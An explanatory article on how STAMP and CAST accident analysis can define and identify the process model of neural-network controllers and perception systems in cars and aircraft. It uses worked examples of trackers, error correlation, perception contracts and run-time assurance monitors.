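# What counts as a neural network's process model in STAMP accident analysis

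## STAMP, CAST and what a process model is

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to explain accidents in complex systems, especially those that depend on software. Older models explain an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, and the tank bursts. In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate control, meaning that a person, program or organisation was responsible for keeping the system within safe limits, but the system went outside them.

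Often the explanation is that the controller had a wrong picture of the thing it was controlling. Leveson calls that picture the process model. An investigator can ask a pilot what the picture was, or read the code and logs of an ordinary program. A trained neural network is harder to investigate, because nobody wrote the picture into it and it isn't obvious that it has one. *CAST for AI Systems* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), describes a project to analyse AI incidents with CAST, the accident-analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. Anyone who does this will eventually have to write something under "process model" for a network.

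### The control loop

The basic unit of STAMP is a feedback loop. A controller sends commands to a process through actuators and receives feedback from it through sensors. The controller picks each command using a decision procedure called the control algorithm. Loops form a hierarchy. For example, an aircraft's brake computer controls the brakes, the flight crew controls the brake computer, and air traffic control instructs the crew.

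In STAMP, a system is safe when its controllers together enforce a set of safety constraints. For a chemical reactor with a water-cooled condenser, one constraint might be that water must flow whenever the catalyst valve is open. An accident means that the system violated a constraint, and the analyst has to find out why the controls didn't enforce it.

A system can violate a safety constraint even when every component works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't include it. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and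 the software followed its requirements, so a search for a broken component would have found none.

The shutdown command was what Leveson and Thomas call an unsafe control action, which is a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller can omit it when it is needed, or give it when it does harm. The controller can also give it too early, too late or out of order. If the command has a duration, the controller can stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

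Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. Braking is correct after landing but dangerous during takeoff. Leveson and Thomas require analysts to describe this context as the true state of the world. "The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a proper unsafe control action, but "The autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not, because it includes a cause in the description of the event. The whole idea of a process-model flaw depends on this rule. The flaw is a mismatch between the true state and the controller's picture of it, so the analyst has to record the two separately.

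### Where CAST asks for the flaw

Analysts apply STAMP through two methods. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before anything has gone wrong, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to examine an accident afterwards.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, sets out CAST in nine steps. In the first five, the investigator identifies the system and the hazard, lists the safety constraints, draws the control structure, establishes the events, and works out what happened at the physical level. In the sixth, the investigator moves up the control structure one level at a time to find how each controller contributed to the loss. For each flawed decision or command, the investigator must record what information the decision-maker had and lacked, what pressures applied, which parts of the process model were wrong, and why. The last three steps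 cover coordination between controllers, changes over time, and recommendations.

Leveson's worked example is a fictional chemical plant, Citichem, where water gets into a storage tank and reacts with the contents, releasing a toxic cloud that kills more than four hundred people. In the entry for the plant manager, she classes agreeing to extra production without the resources to do it safely as an unsafe decision, and the threat that head office might close the plant as context. The process-model flaws she lists include that the manager did not know about the water found in the tank and wrongly believed that the pumps had been overhauled. The plant had no system for reporting problems, so news of the water depended on chance meetings and never reached him.

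Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", because the phrase alone doesn't identify anything an engineer can fix. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn of the same habit, which they call "root cause seduction". Investigators settle on an operator's mistake or a technical failure, repair the symptom, and have the same accident again. Analysts could easily stop at "the network misclassified the object" in the same way.

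### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the unit's constant, and a is the unit's output, called its activation. Suppose a unit has inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 4 and −1, and a constant of 1. The sum is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. A common choice of f keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes the activation 1. The units in the next layer take that 1 as an input. Units in a large network do the same calculation with billions of weights in total.

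Training sets the weights. Engineers start with roughly random weights, run the network on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and have a computer adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. When they have no correct answers, they can score the network's behaviour and adjust the weights to raise the score.

After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. Some networks also carry activations forward from one moment to the next, which gives them a kind of memory. Nobody chooses the individual weights in either kind of network, and usually nobody specifies what an activation inside the network should represent.

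Two uses of networks matter for control. A perception network turns sensor data into estimates that another component uses. For example, it might turn a camera image into "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", which a separate planner uses to decide whether to brake. A policy network turns observations directly into commands, such as a brake pressure or a steering angle. The arithmetic inside the two can be nearly identical, but their outputs differ. Designers fixed in advance what "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" means, so an investigator can compare it with the street. The investigator can't check a brake pressure in the same way, because a command doesn't specify whether anyone was in the road.

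### Three definitions

Leveson has described the process model in three ways over fifteen years, once with Thomas. The differences hardly matter for ordinary controllers, which is probably why nobody has had to settle them, but they lead to different accident reports when the controller is a policy network.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that any controller, human or automated, needs a model of the process to control it effectively. This model contains the required relationship among the system variables (which Leveson also calls the control laws), the current state (the present values of those variables), and the ways the process can change state. The simplest case is a thermostat, whose model contains the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few control laws.

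In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe a process model as the internal beliefs a controller uses to make decisions. The control algorithm is separate, and is the decision-making process that uses those beliefs. The beliefs can cover current and previous states, how the process behaves over time, predictions, other controllers, and the sensors themselves. In a footnote, they also count the tuning constants of a standard industrial controller as beliefs about dynamics.

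The most recent version, from April 2026, is the narrowest. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson describes the process model as a model of the current state of the process, and adds that in software it may be stored in variables that the algorithm uses to choose its commands.

The thermostat shows where the definitions part ways.

| What the thermostat contains | 2011 book | 2018 handbook | 2026 article |
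| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The room is at 17 °C" | process model | process model | process model |
| "The heater warms the room" | process model | process model | not mentioned |
| "Below 20 °C, turn the heater on" | process model, as a control law | control algorithm | software algorithm |

The bottom left cell is debatable. Elsewhere in the same chapter of her 2011 book, Leveson treats the control algorithm as a separate part of the controller, and uses "control law" for the function that works on the values of the system variables. So the rule for turning on the heater could go in either place. This ambiguity does no harm in a thermostat, because anyone can see the rule and the temperature separately.

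Suppose a car's policy network reads camera images and sets brake pressure, and the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The 2011 definition includes the control laws in the process model, so all of the network's weights belong to the model, because the same weights estimate, predict and decide. Every bad command is then a process-model flaw by definition. The investigator can always record this flaw, but doing so adds nothing to the statement that the command was bad.

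The 2026 definition causes the opposite problem. An investigator who looks for a variable called something like "pedestrian ahead" won't find one. The activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so in a loose sense they are software variables, but no designer gave them that meaning. On a strict reading the network has no process model, and the investigator has to leave the entry blank. The definition also leaves out how the process changes, which is a problem even for Leveson's main example in the article, a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone involved believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The mistake was about what the reactor would do when heated, so a complete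 and accurate list of its current temperatures and pressures would not have corrected it.

The 2018 definition is the most useful of the three here because it separates the process model from the control algorithm. This lets an investigator ask whether the network failed to register the pedestrian, or registered the pedestrian and produced the wrong command. These faults call for different repairs. The definition's weakness is the word "belief", which suits a pilot much better than a set of weights.

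So it makes sense to keep the separation and drop the word. The process model is what a controller holds about the process it controls, and it has two parts. The state estimate is the controller's values for the current condition of the process. The assumed dynamics are the controller's assumptions about how the process changes, over time and in response to commands. For a car, "the process" has to include the road and the people on it. The rule that uses the process model to produce a command belongs to the control algorithm. So does the thermostat's setpoint, because it is a target, not a fact about the room. A process-model flaw is a mismatch between either part and reality that helps explain an unsafe control action.

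This definition sets out what would count as a network's process model. A given network may not have one that anyone can find, and an investigator needs evidence to determine whether it does.

### Four routes to a flaw

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a process model can come to differ from reality:

- The controller receives wrong feedback, as when the Mars Polar Lander's legs sent false touchdown signals.
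- The controller receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a guidance unit sent an error message, and the software that controlled the rocket's attitude processed the message as flight data.
- The feedback comes late or never arrives. On a wet runway an aircraft's wheels can skim over the water without spinning up, so the brake computer gets no sign that the aircraft has landed.
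- The feedback does not exist, because nobody designed it in. The Moerdijk reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed inside it.

All four routes involve feedback, and they mostly explain how a state estimate goes wrong. Leveson had earlier noted that the model could also be wrong from the beginning, because of its design or, if the controller is human, because of training. The false assumption about the catalyst at Moerdijk is close to this case, because the plant's designers shared it and the operators started out with it. If a network's weights stay fixed after training, an error present from the beginning is the natural explanation to consider for a flaw in the assumed dynamics.

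The handbook's worked example follows the second route. Many airliners have an autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after touchdown. The same control unit runs anti-skid, which pulses the brakes when the wheels start to skid. The unsafe control action is that the armed autobrake does not command braking during the landing roll, and the hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little.

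Leveson and Thomas work backwards from the missing braking command. One possible explanation is that the controller's process model represents the aircraft as already stopped. They then ask how the model could be wrong in this way while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. During anti-skid operation, the wheel-speed signal may drop to zero for a moment. The controller treats zero wheel speed as zero aircraft speed and sets its state estimate to "stopped". The control algorithm then responds correctly for a stopped aircraft and issues no braking command.

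Each part of the definition applies to this example. The state estimate is false, but the control algorithm, in the narrow sense of the rule from estimate to command, is fine. The assumed dynamics are either missing or unused. An aircraft moving at 100 knots cannot stop within a tenth of a second, and a controller that used this fact would have rejected the reading. An engineer could make the controller use these dynamics or add a second source of information. For detecting skids, Leveson and Thomas already list an inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's own motion, alongside the wheel-speed sensors.

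Analysts have some choice in where to assign a fault. In an appendix to the handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that the control algorithm both generates commands and keeps the process model up to date. On that account, the rule "zero wheel speed means stopped" is a fault in the algorithm, and the false value it produces is a fault in the model. They add that it makes no difference if an analyst separates the updating from the rest of the algorithm. An accident report can give both the false value and the rule that produced it.

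A page after the autobrake example, they include nearly the same event in a list of sensor problems, as a case of correct but misleading information: a sensor reports zero wheel speed when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving. Whether the sensor is measuring the wrong thing or the controller is misreading a good measurement depends on where the analyst draws the line between the two. The choice is harmless for a brake unit, since a second measure of speed would fix the problem under either description. A perception network, however, could be counted as part of the sensor or part of the controller.

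## Where a perception network sits in the control loop

A self-driving car might have three pieces of software between its camera and its brakes. The detector, a perception network, takes one image at a time and outputs a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score. The tracker matches these objects with the ones in earlier images and keeps a running list. The planner reads the running list and chooses the commands.

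The planner needs each object's velocity as well as its position, but a standard detector gives only the position of the two. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) points out that such a detector doesn't connect the objects in consecutive images. The tracker works out the velocity, and many trackers also keep a probability that each object exists. To carry the list forward from one image to the next, the tracker uses a motion model, which is a rule for how objects move. The list is the process model's state estimate and the motion model is its assumed dynamics, so an analyst can easily find both parts in this car without looking inside the network.

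Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the car's path. The detector labels the pedestrian "other", a class for things like blowing litter, and the car drives on. The unsafe control action is that the planner does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the path. How the accident report explains this action depends on where the analyst places the network in the control loop.

### Three places to put the network

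The simplest choice is to count the camera and the network together as one sensor that outputs labels. A wrong label is then incorrect feedback. If the network misses a pedestrian, the feedback never arrives, and if the designers gave it no class for pedestrians, the feedback does not exist. The process model is the tracked object list, which is wrong because its input was wrong. The investigator then treats this sensor like any other and looks for causes that Leveson and Thomas list, such as unexpected conditions around the sensor, changes in it over time, and a design that could never have supplied the feedback. The investigator should also ask why the rest of the controller relied on a sensor that was known to make mistakes. The drawback is that this choice puts a dirty lens and a poor set of training images in the same category.

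A second option is to put the network inside the controller, as the part that interprets feedback. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, draws a generic controller with a separate box for interpreting feedback and updating the process model, and a detector fits that box well. The feedback is now the camera image, and the process model is still the tracked object list. If the image shows the pedestrian clearly, the controller received correct feedback and misread it. If glare hid the pedestrian, the feedback was already bad when it reached the network. So the investigator looks at the image first, and then at the training data and the tracker's rule for combining labels.

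The analyst can also treat the network itself as a controller. *UniSTPA* (2025), a version of STPA for driving systems built from neural networks, goes in this direction. It argues against drawing the whole driving system as one black box, which would keep the analyst from examining how the internal modules interact. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions in each module and at each stage of development, starting with data collection. On this view, the label "other" is the network's own unsafe control action, and if the image was good, the cause is still that the network misread its feedback. For the planner, the label is an unsafe input from another controller, which Leveson and Thomas treat as a separate cause from the four routes to a process-model flaw.

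With this third choice, the investigator has to identify the detector's own process model. It can't be the tracked list, because the detector never reads it. If the detector has its own state estimate, it is somewhere in the activations, and finding it takes a lot of work for little gain. The detector also fits the definition of a controller badly, since a label isn't a command and the detector gets no feedback about what its labels led to. The choice makes more sense for networks that output commands directly. An analyst can keep the best part of *UniSTPA* without making this choice, because the teams that collected the data and trained the network are controllers in the ordinary STAMP sense and belong in the control structure anyway.

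| Network counted as | Route for the wrong label | Process model | What the investigator examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor | Incorrect feedback | Tracked object list | When the camera and network give bad output, and why the controller relied on them |
| The part of the controller that interprets feedback | Correct feedback, misread (if the image was good) | Tracked object list | The image, the training data and the rule for combining labels |
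| A controller | Misread feedback for the network; unsafe input for the planner | Tracked object list for the planner; unknown for the network | The network's activations and training |

The choice also affects how analysts classify the accident. Thomas separates cases in which the feedback correctly showed the dangerous situation (Class 1) from cases in which it did not (Class 2). The mislabelled pedestrian is Class 2 if the network is a sensor and Class 1 if it is part of the controller. Analysts counting classes over the same accidents could therefore get very different totals, so they should state in their reports whether they treated the network as a sensor or as part of the controller.

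For a car like this one, the network usually fits best in the interpreting part of the controller, because placing it there separates bad images from bad readings of good images. The process model is the tracked list under every option, at least for the planner. In a system without a tracker, it may just be the network's latest output. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a system, in which Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre of a taxiway, and the controller steers by that estimate. A wrong output from TaxiNet is immediately a wrong state estimate, which it might not be if a tracker processed it first.

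### How a tracker combines labels

Control engineers have a standard way of estimating a state that they can't observe directly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) suggests that the process model of a traditional controller might be "some form of estimation". One common form is a probability for every state the process could be in, which the software updates after each command and observation:

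b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

- s is a possible state before the update, and s′ is a possible state after it.
- b(s) is the probability of s before the update, and b′(s′) is the probability of s′ after it.
- a is the command that the controller has just given.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the process moves from s to s′ under that command.
- o is the new observation, which in this car is the network's label.
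- O(o | s′) is the probability of getting that observation if the true state is s′.
- Σₛ means "add up over every possible earlier state s".
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The software calculates the right-hand side for every s′ and then divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Engineers call b a belief state, which is an unfortunate name here because having b doesn't imply having a mind. The belief state is only a list of numbers that add up to 1, and someone could calculate it on paper.

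In STAMP's terms, b is the state estimate and T is the assumed dynamics. O describes the network rather than the road, so an investigator should record it as part of the rule for interpreting feedback. Including it matters because a wrong O can make the state estimate wrong even when T is right.

Suppose the tracker must classify an object as a pedestrian or something else, and the two classes start out equally likely. The true class does not change, so T moves no probability between states and the sum over earlier states is b(s′). The network labels both classes correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, so a mistake in one image does not make a mistake in the next more likely. Each "pedestrian" label then multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "other" label divides them by 9.

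| Latest label | Odds of a pedestrian | Probability of a pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (none yet) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| pedestrian | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| pedestrian | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| other | 9 to 1 | 90% |

After three images, the latest label is "other" but the state estimate still favours a pedestrian by 9 to 1. If the object is a pedestrian, the network's latest label is wrong but the process model is still right. If the car then fails to brake, the investigator should look at the planner, which may have been reading the latest label instead of the tracker's estimate. If the labels are instead "other", "other", "pedestrian", the latest label is correct but the estimate is 9 to 1 against a pedestrian. Labels that keep changing are a practical problem, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car killed a pedestrian. An investigator who has only the last label before a crash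 doesn't yet know what the process model was.

### When errors come in runs

The calculation counts every label as independent evidence, but labels from a video are rarely independent. If a shadow hides a pedestrian's legs in one image, it probably still hides them a tenth of a second later, and the network is likely to make the same mistake again.

A small change to the example shows how much this matters. The network still labels 90% of images correctly, but each new label now has an 80% chance of copying the previous one and only a 20% chance of being a fresh attempt. If the object is a pedestrian, a "pedestrian" label follows another one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If it is something else, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of getting pedestrian, pedestrian, other is therefore:

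- for a pedestrian, 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0176
- for anything else, 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.0148

The correct odds are about 1.2 to 1, not 9 to 1. The second "pedestrian" label adds almost nothing because it is probably a copy. The "other" label can't be a copy, so it counts fully and cancels the first label.

The more dangerous case is a real pedestrian whom the network labels "other" three times in a row. With independent errors, this happens once in a thousand times, and the tracker calculates odds of 729 to 1 against a pedestrian. With copying, it happens about once in 15 times (0.1 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.067), and the correct odds are only 13 to 1 against, but a tracker that assumes independence will still calculate 729 to 1. An investigator who stops at "the network misclassified the pedestrian" will miss that the tracker's assumption turned the network's errors into near certainty that no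 pedestrian was there.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, found the same problem with missed detections. In one recording, a detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. The tracker started with a 99.9% probability that the car existed. If the detector misses a car 5% of the time and the misses are independent, three misses in a row reduce that probability to 11%. If misses tend to persist, it falls only to 87.5%.

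They solved this by adding a hidden yes-or-no variable to each tracked object for whether the detector can currently pick it up. This improved tracking with all three detectors they tried. In STAMP's terms, they repaired the process model without changing the network. Another approach is to be more selective about which labels to combine. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) describes a system that combines confidence scores from two views of an object on the assumption that the views are independent, with a setting for how strictly to apply that assumption. The best setting was different for pedestrians and cyclists, and it hardly mattered for cars because the detector already recognised them well.

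### State estimates an investigator can inspect

To get O right, engineers need a description of how the network errs. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) and *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) both use the simplest kind, writing the output of perception as W + ε, where W is the actual world and ε is the error. Together they cover missed detections, random noise, random jumps and limited bias. This is a mathematical version of the sensor option, because it describes the output but not how the network produced it.

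For labels, engineers can count the errors instead. Watson and colleagues ran TaxiNet on images with known answers and counted how often each true state led to each output, which gives an estimate of O. They did this separately for bright and dark images, and the network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network got both position and heading right in 499 dark images and only the position right in 621.

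They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming it very probably starts in the right position. The probability was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. When they pooled the images, it was 31%, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. The pooled calculation treats the light as if it changed at random at every step, but a dark taxiway usually stays dark. This is the independence mistake again, and splitting the data by lighting removes much of it.

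Counts from a limited number of images are still only estimates. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace each number in O with a range that probably contains the true value, and then carry the ranges through the update. Their worked example has two states, which for a car could be "clear" and "blocked". At first, the probability that the road is clear is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then outputs "clear", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 on a clear road and 0.2 to 0.4 on a blocked one. The lowest and highest possible results are:

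- lowest: (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538
- highest: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

If driving on is safe only when the road is clear, and the designers require a probability of at least 0.6 that it is clear, the software blocks the command. Using the middle of each range gives a probability of 0.73, which would have allowed the command.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches in a simulation of TaxiNet, using the setting that gave each the fewest failures. The aircraft left the safe area in 25.5% of runs with ranges and 35.5% with single numbers. But the software blocked every available command more often with ranges, in 21.5% of runs compared with 15.5%. The calculation was also too slow for the two largest of their four test systems.

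The method assumes that the designers know the dynamics exactly, that the process has a limited number of states, and that the true error rates lie within the ranges. The rates may vary from step to step, but only within those ranges, so the method can still fail when errors come in long runs. In the copying example, the network is wrong 10% of the time overall but 82% of the time just after an error. More data would only narrow the range around 10%.

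An estimate can also be a list of possible situations. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, use a network that answers questions about images, such as whether a shelf is clear. They take the probability it gives to "yes" for each question, multiply these probabilities to score whole situations, and rule out impossible ones, such as a carton in two places. The software keeps the smallest set of situations whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, say 90%. If the network in a kitchen robot gave only a 60% probability that the top shelf was clear, the robot would keep both possibilities and put the milk on the bottom shelf.

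When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the questions, the 90% sets contained the true situation 81% to 93% of the time in three test domains, falling short of 90% in two of them. The single best guess was right only 29% to 79% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent, which Azran and Keren say is probably false in practice, because poor lighting can spoil several answers at once. When they simulated errors with a shared cause, the sets still contained the truth in 84% to 98% of cases, while the best guess was correct in as few as 3.8%. The sets also grew to up to 4.6 times the necessary size. The sets' accuracy is encouraging, but the test covered only errors that coincide in one image, not errors that persist over time.

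Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start with a perception contract, which gives the outputs the network may produce for each true state. They reverse it to find, for any output, the set of true states that could have produced it. For example, if the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, the set might run from 14 to 25 metres, and the controller would act on the most dangerous value, 14. They tested this on a simulated cruise control that had violated its safety limits in 45 scenarios. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made journeys 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to sets that did not always contain the true state.

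A perception contract also gives investigators a specification for the network, which networks usually lack. When Thomas analyses the Mars Polar Lander, he takes "no failure" to mean that the sensor's output matched its specification for the input it received. The leg sensor responded to vibration above a certain level, so an investigator can reason back from the signal to the vibration. With a perception contract, an investigator can check after a crash whether the true distance was in the contract's set. If it was, the designers had allowed for an error of that size, and the investigator should ask why the controller did not act on the dangerous end of the set. If it wasn't, the contract was wrong, and the investigator should look for conditions that the contract's data did not cover.

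## Four ways to represent a policy network

A policy network outputs commands and may contain no labelled variable for the state of the process. If one network replaces the detector, tracker and planner, there is no longer a tracked object list that the investigator can copy into the report as the process model.

Analysts can still represent such a network in at least four ways, and each leads to a different entry.

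| How the analyst represents the network | What goes under "process model" |
| --- | --- |
| One box with a separate monitor | The monitor's model, and "unknown" for the network |
| A series of layers or modules | Whatever an investigator can establish about each part's output |
| Behaviour under test | "Not established", with the test results |
| Weights as stored assumptions | The process dynamics that the weights suit |

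### One box with a monitor

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analyse a hypothetical flight test in which a wingman aircraft has to fly itself into formation with a lead aircraft piloted by a human. A policy network receives position reports for both aircraft and outputs pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands. Its developers would train it by reinforcement learning, in which a computer adjusts the network's weights to raise a score over many simulated flights.

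The network sends its commands to a run-time assurance monitor, which is ordinary software that checks each command against safety limits. The monitor passes safe commands on to the aircraft and replaces each unsafe one with the closest safe command. A safety pilot on board can also take over at any time.

For each limit, the monitor calculates a margin h, which is positive while the aircraft is safe. It allows only commands that satisfy:

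ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

- x is the state, which includes the positions of the two aircraft.
- u is the command.
- ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. The monitor calculates it from equations of motion.
- α is a function that the designers choose. It is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows.

The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero.

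Suppose the wingman is directly behind the lead, h is the distance beyond the minimum separation, and u is the closing speed. The margin shrinks at the closing speed, so ḣ = −u. If the designers choose α(h) = 0.1h, the rule becomes u ≤ 0.1h. With a margin of 20 metres, the wingman may close at up to 2 metres per second. If the network's command is 6, the monitor sends 2. (A real aircraft can't change speed instantly, so a real margin has to take the current closing speed into account, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.)

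The process model has two explicit parts here, the state estimate (20 metres) and the assumed dynamics (ḣ = −u), and either can be wrong. If an error in the lead's position report raises the calculated margin to 35 metres, the monitor allows a closing speed of 3.5 metres per second instead of 2. If the lead slows by 3 metres per second, the wingman closes at 5 metres per second, but the monitor still calculates 2 because its equation assumes the lead's speed is constant.

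But this is the monitor's process model. The analyst would have to write "unknown" for the network's. Hobbs and colleagues trace the network's unsafe commands to training that did not consider the safety constraints, rather than using a process model to explain them. They require developers to penalise violations or include a monitor during training.

The evidence about the monitor would be good, because the design records the inputs and outputs of both the network and the monitor, and whether the monitor was active. After an accident, an investigator could put the recorded position reports back into the monitor's equations and compare the resulting margins with an independent track of the two aircraft. The design also has the network send the crew an "explanation of plan". This explanation is another output of the network, so someone would have to show that it describes whatever produced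 the commands before an investigator could report it as the network's process model.

One weakness is that the monitor and the network receive the same position reports from the airframe, so a false report can cause a bad command and also cause the monitor to approve it. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to catch this by comparing the instruments with the view outside.

The monitor's model also leaves out jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft, which can make the wingman lose control. The pilot watches for jet wash, and training should discourage the network from flying within 50 feet of the lead's path over the previous 60 seconds. If the wingman crashed in jet wash, investigators could learn very little about the cause from the monitor's log, even if the log was completely correct.

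This representation is still the most useful starting point for a system that has a monitor, because engineers can correct an equation or add a sensor. It also leads the investigator to ask why nothing stopped the bad command, which is often easier to answer than why the network gave it. If there is no monitor, the representation leaves only a box marked "unknown".

### Layer by layer

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried to look inside the network. They searched for papers that combined STPA or STAMP with machine learning or autonomous systems, found 144, and kept 31 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't really combine the two. In all 31, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component, so none of them looked inside a network. Only two covered development as well as operation. The collection includes a smart television and leaves out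 the analysis by Hobbs and colleagues, so it isn't a census of learned controllers.

Their own method, DeepSTPA, adds the development process to the control diagram and divides the network into its layers. They apply it to an automatic emergency braking system built on a Q-network. A Q-network outputs one number for each available command, called a Q value:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

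Here s is the situation, a is the command, and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores that follow at each step. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later scores count for less. When the system is in use, the software normally picks the command with the highest Q value.

For the component as a whole, the unsafe control action is that the braking system does not give the correct command. DeepSTPA adds two more inside the network: a convolution layer has too large a kernel or stride, and the estimated Q value differs from the true maximum.

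A convolution layer slides a small window, the kernel, across its input and calculates an output at each stop. The stride is the distance between stops. Suppose a row of an image is 100 pixels wide and a distant pedestrian near the middle covers 8 of them. A 5-pixel kernel with a stride of 1 stops in 96 places, and 12 of them include part of the pedestrian. With a stride of 5, it stops in only 20 places, and two or three include part of the pedestrian. The later layers then get less detail, and the car may fail to brake. Kernel size matters much less here, since an 11-pixel kernel with a stride of 1 still stops in 90 places.

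A large stride could therefore help cause a crash, but it is not an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas require an unsafe control action to have a source, a type, a command, a context and a link to a hazard. A layer doesn't issue its stride as a command. The stride has no context either, because it is the same during every safe stop and every crash. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe.

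The entry works if the source is a person. "The developer sets a stride of 5 when the car must brake for pedestrians 8 pixels wide" needs only a link to the hazard to be complete. Qi and colleagues list this kind of mistake, "wrong hyperparameter setting", as an unsafe control action by developers. Hyperparameters are numbers that developers choose before training, such as kernel size and stride. The coarse layer is then a reason why the network misread correct feedback.

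The entry about Q values is more promising. A wrong Q value could be a process-model flaw, and an investigator can check whether a value is wrong because designers decided what Q values mean. It isn't an unsafe control action either, because a number inside the network isn't a command.

Suppose the training score is −100 for hitting someone and −1 for braking. Just before a crash, the Q values were −1 for braking and 0 for coasting, so the car coasted. An investigator could recreate the situation in a simulator, make the car coast, let the network continue, and average the scores over many runs.

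If the average is close to −100, the Q value was badly wrong, but the investigator still doesn't know why. The network may have failed to register the pedestrian, an error in the state estimate. Or it may have registered the pedestrian but produced a Q value that would be right only if the pedestrian stepped out of the way, an error in the assumed dynamics. If the average is 0 even though the car hits the pedestrian every time, the Q value was accurate. The fault was in the developers' scoring, which gave no penalty for this collision, and the process model may have been fine.

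An analyst could write under "process model" that the Q value for coasting was 0, but coasting scored −98 on average in simulation. That is a solid finding about the network's output. A claim about what one layer represented would need more support, such as a probe and a test of whether changing that layer's activations changes the command. Dividing the network into layers may not help much, because information about a pedestrian can be spread across several of them.

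Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but their evidence is a table of their own ratings. They rate STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", at a higher cost. They didn't have independent analysts try the two methods, and they didn't test either method against a real accident. The STPA results came from an earlier study of a different braking system. A diagram with more arrows will produce more entries, and at least two of the extra entries here are in the wrong category.

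Extra detail can also give false confidence. A diagram of every layer looks thorough even if nobody knows what any of the layers represent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which treats STAMP's usefulness for AI systems as an open question, warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe.

*UniSTPA* uses a coarser version of this representation, with modules instead of layers. It covers driving systems whose jointly trained perception, navigation and planning modules have explicit interfaces. It leaves out the harder case of single networks that go straight from sensor data to commands.

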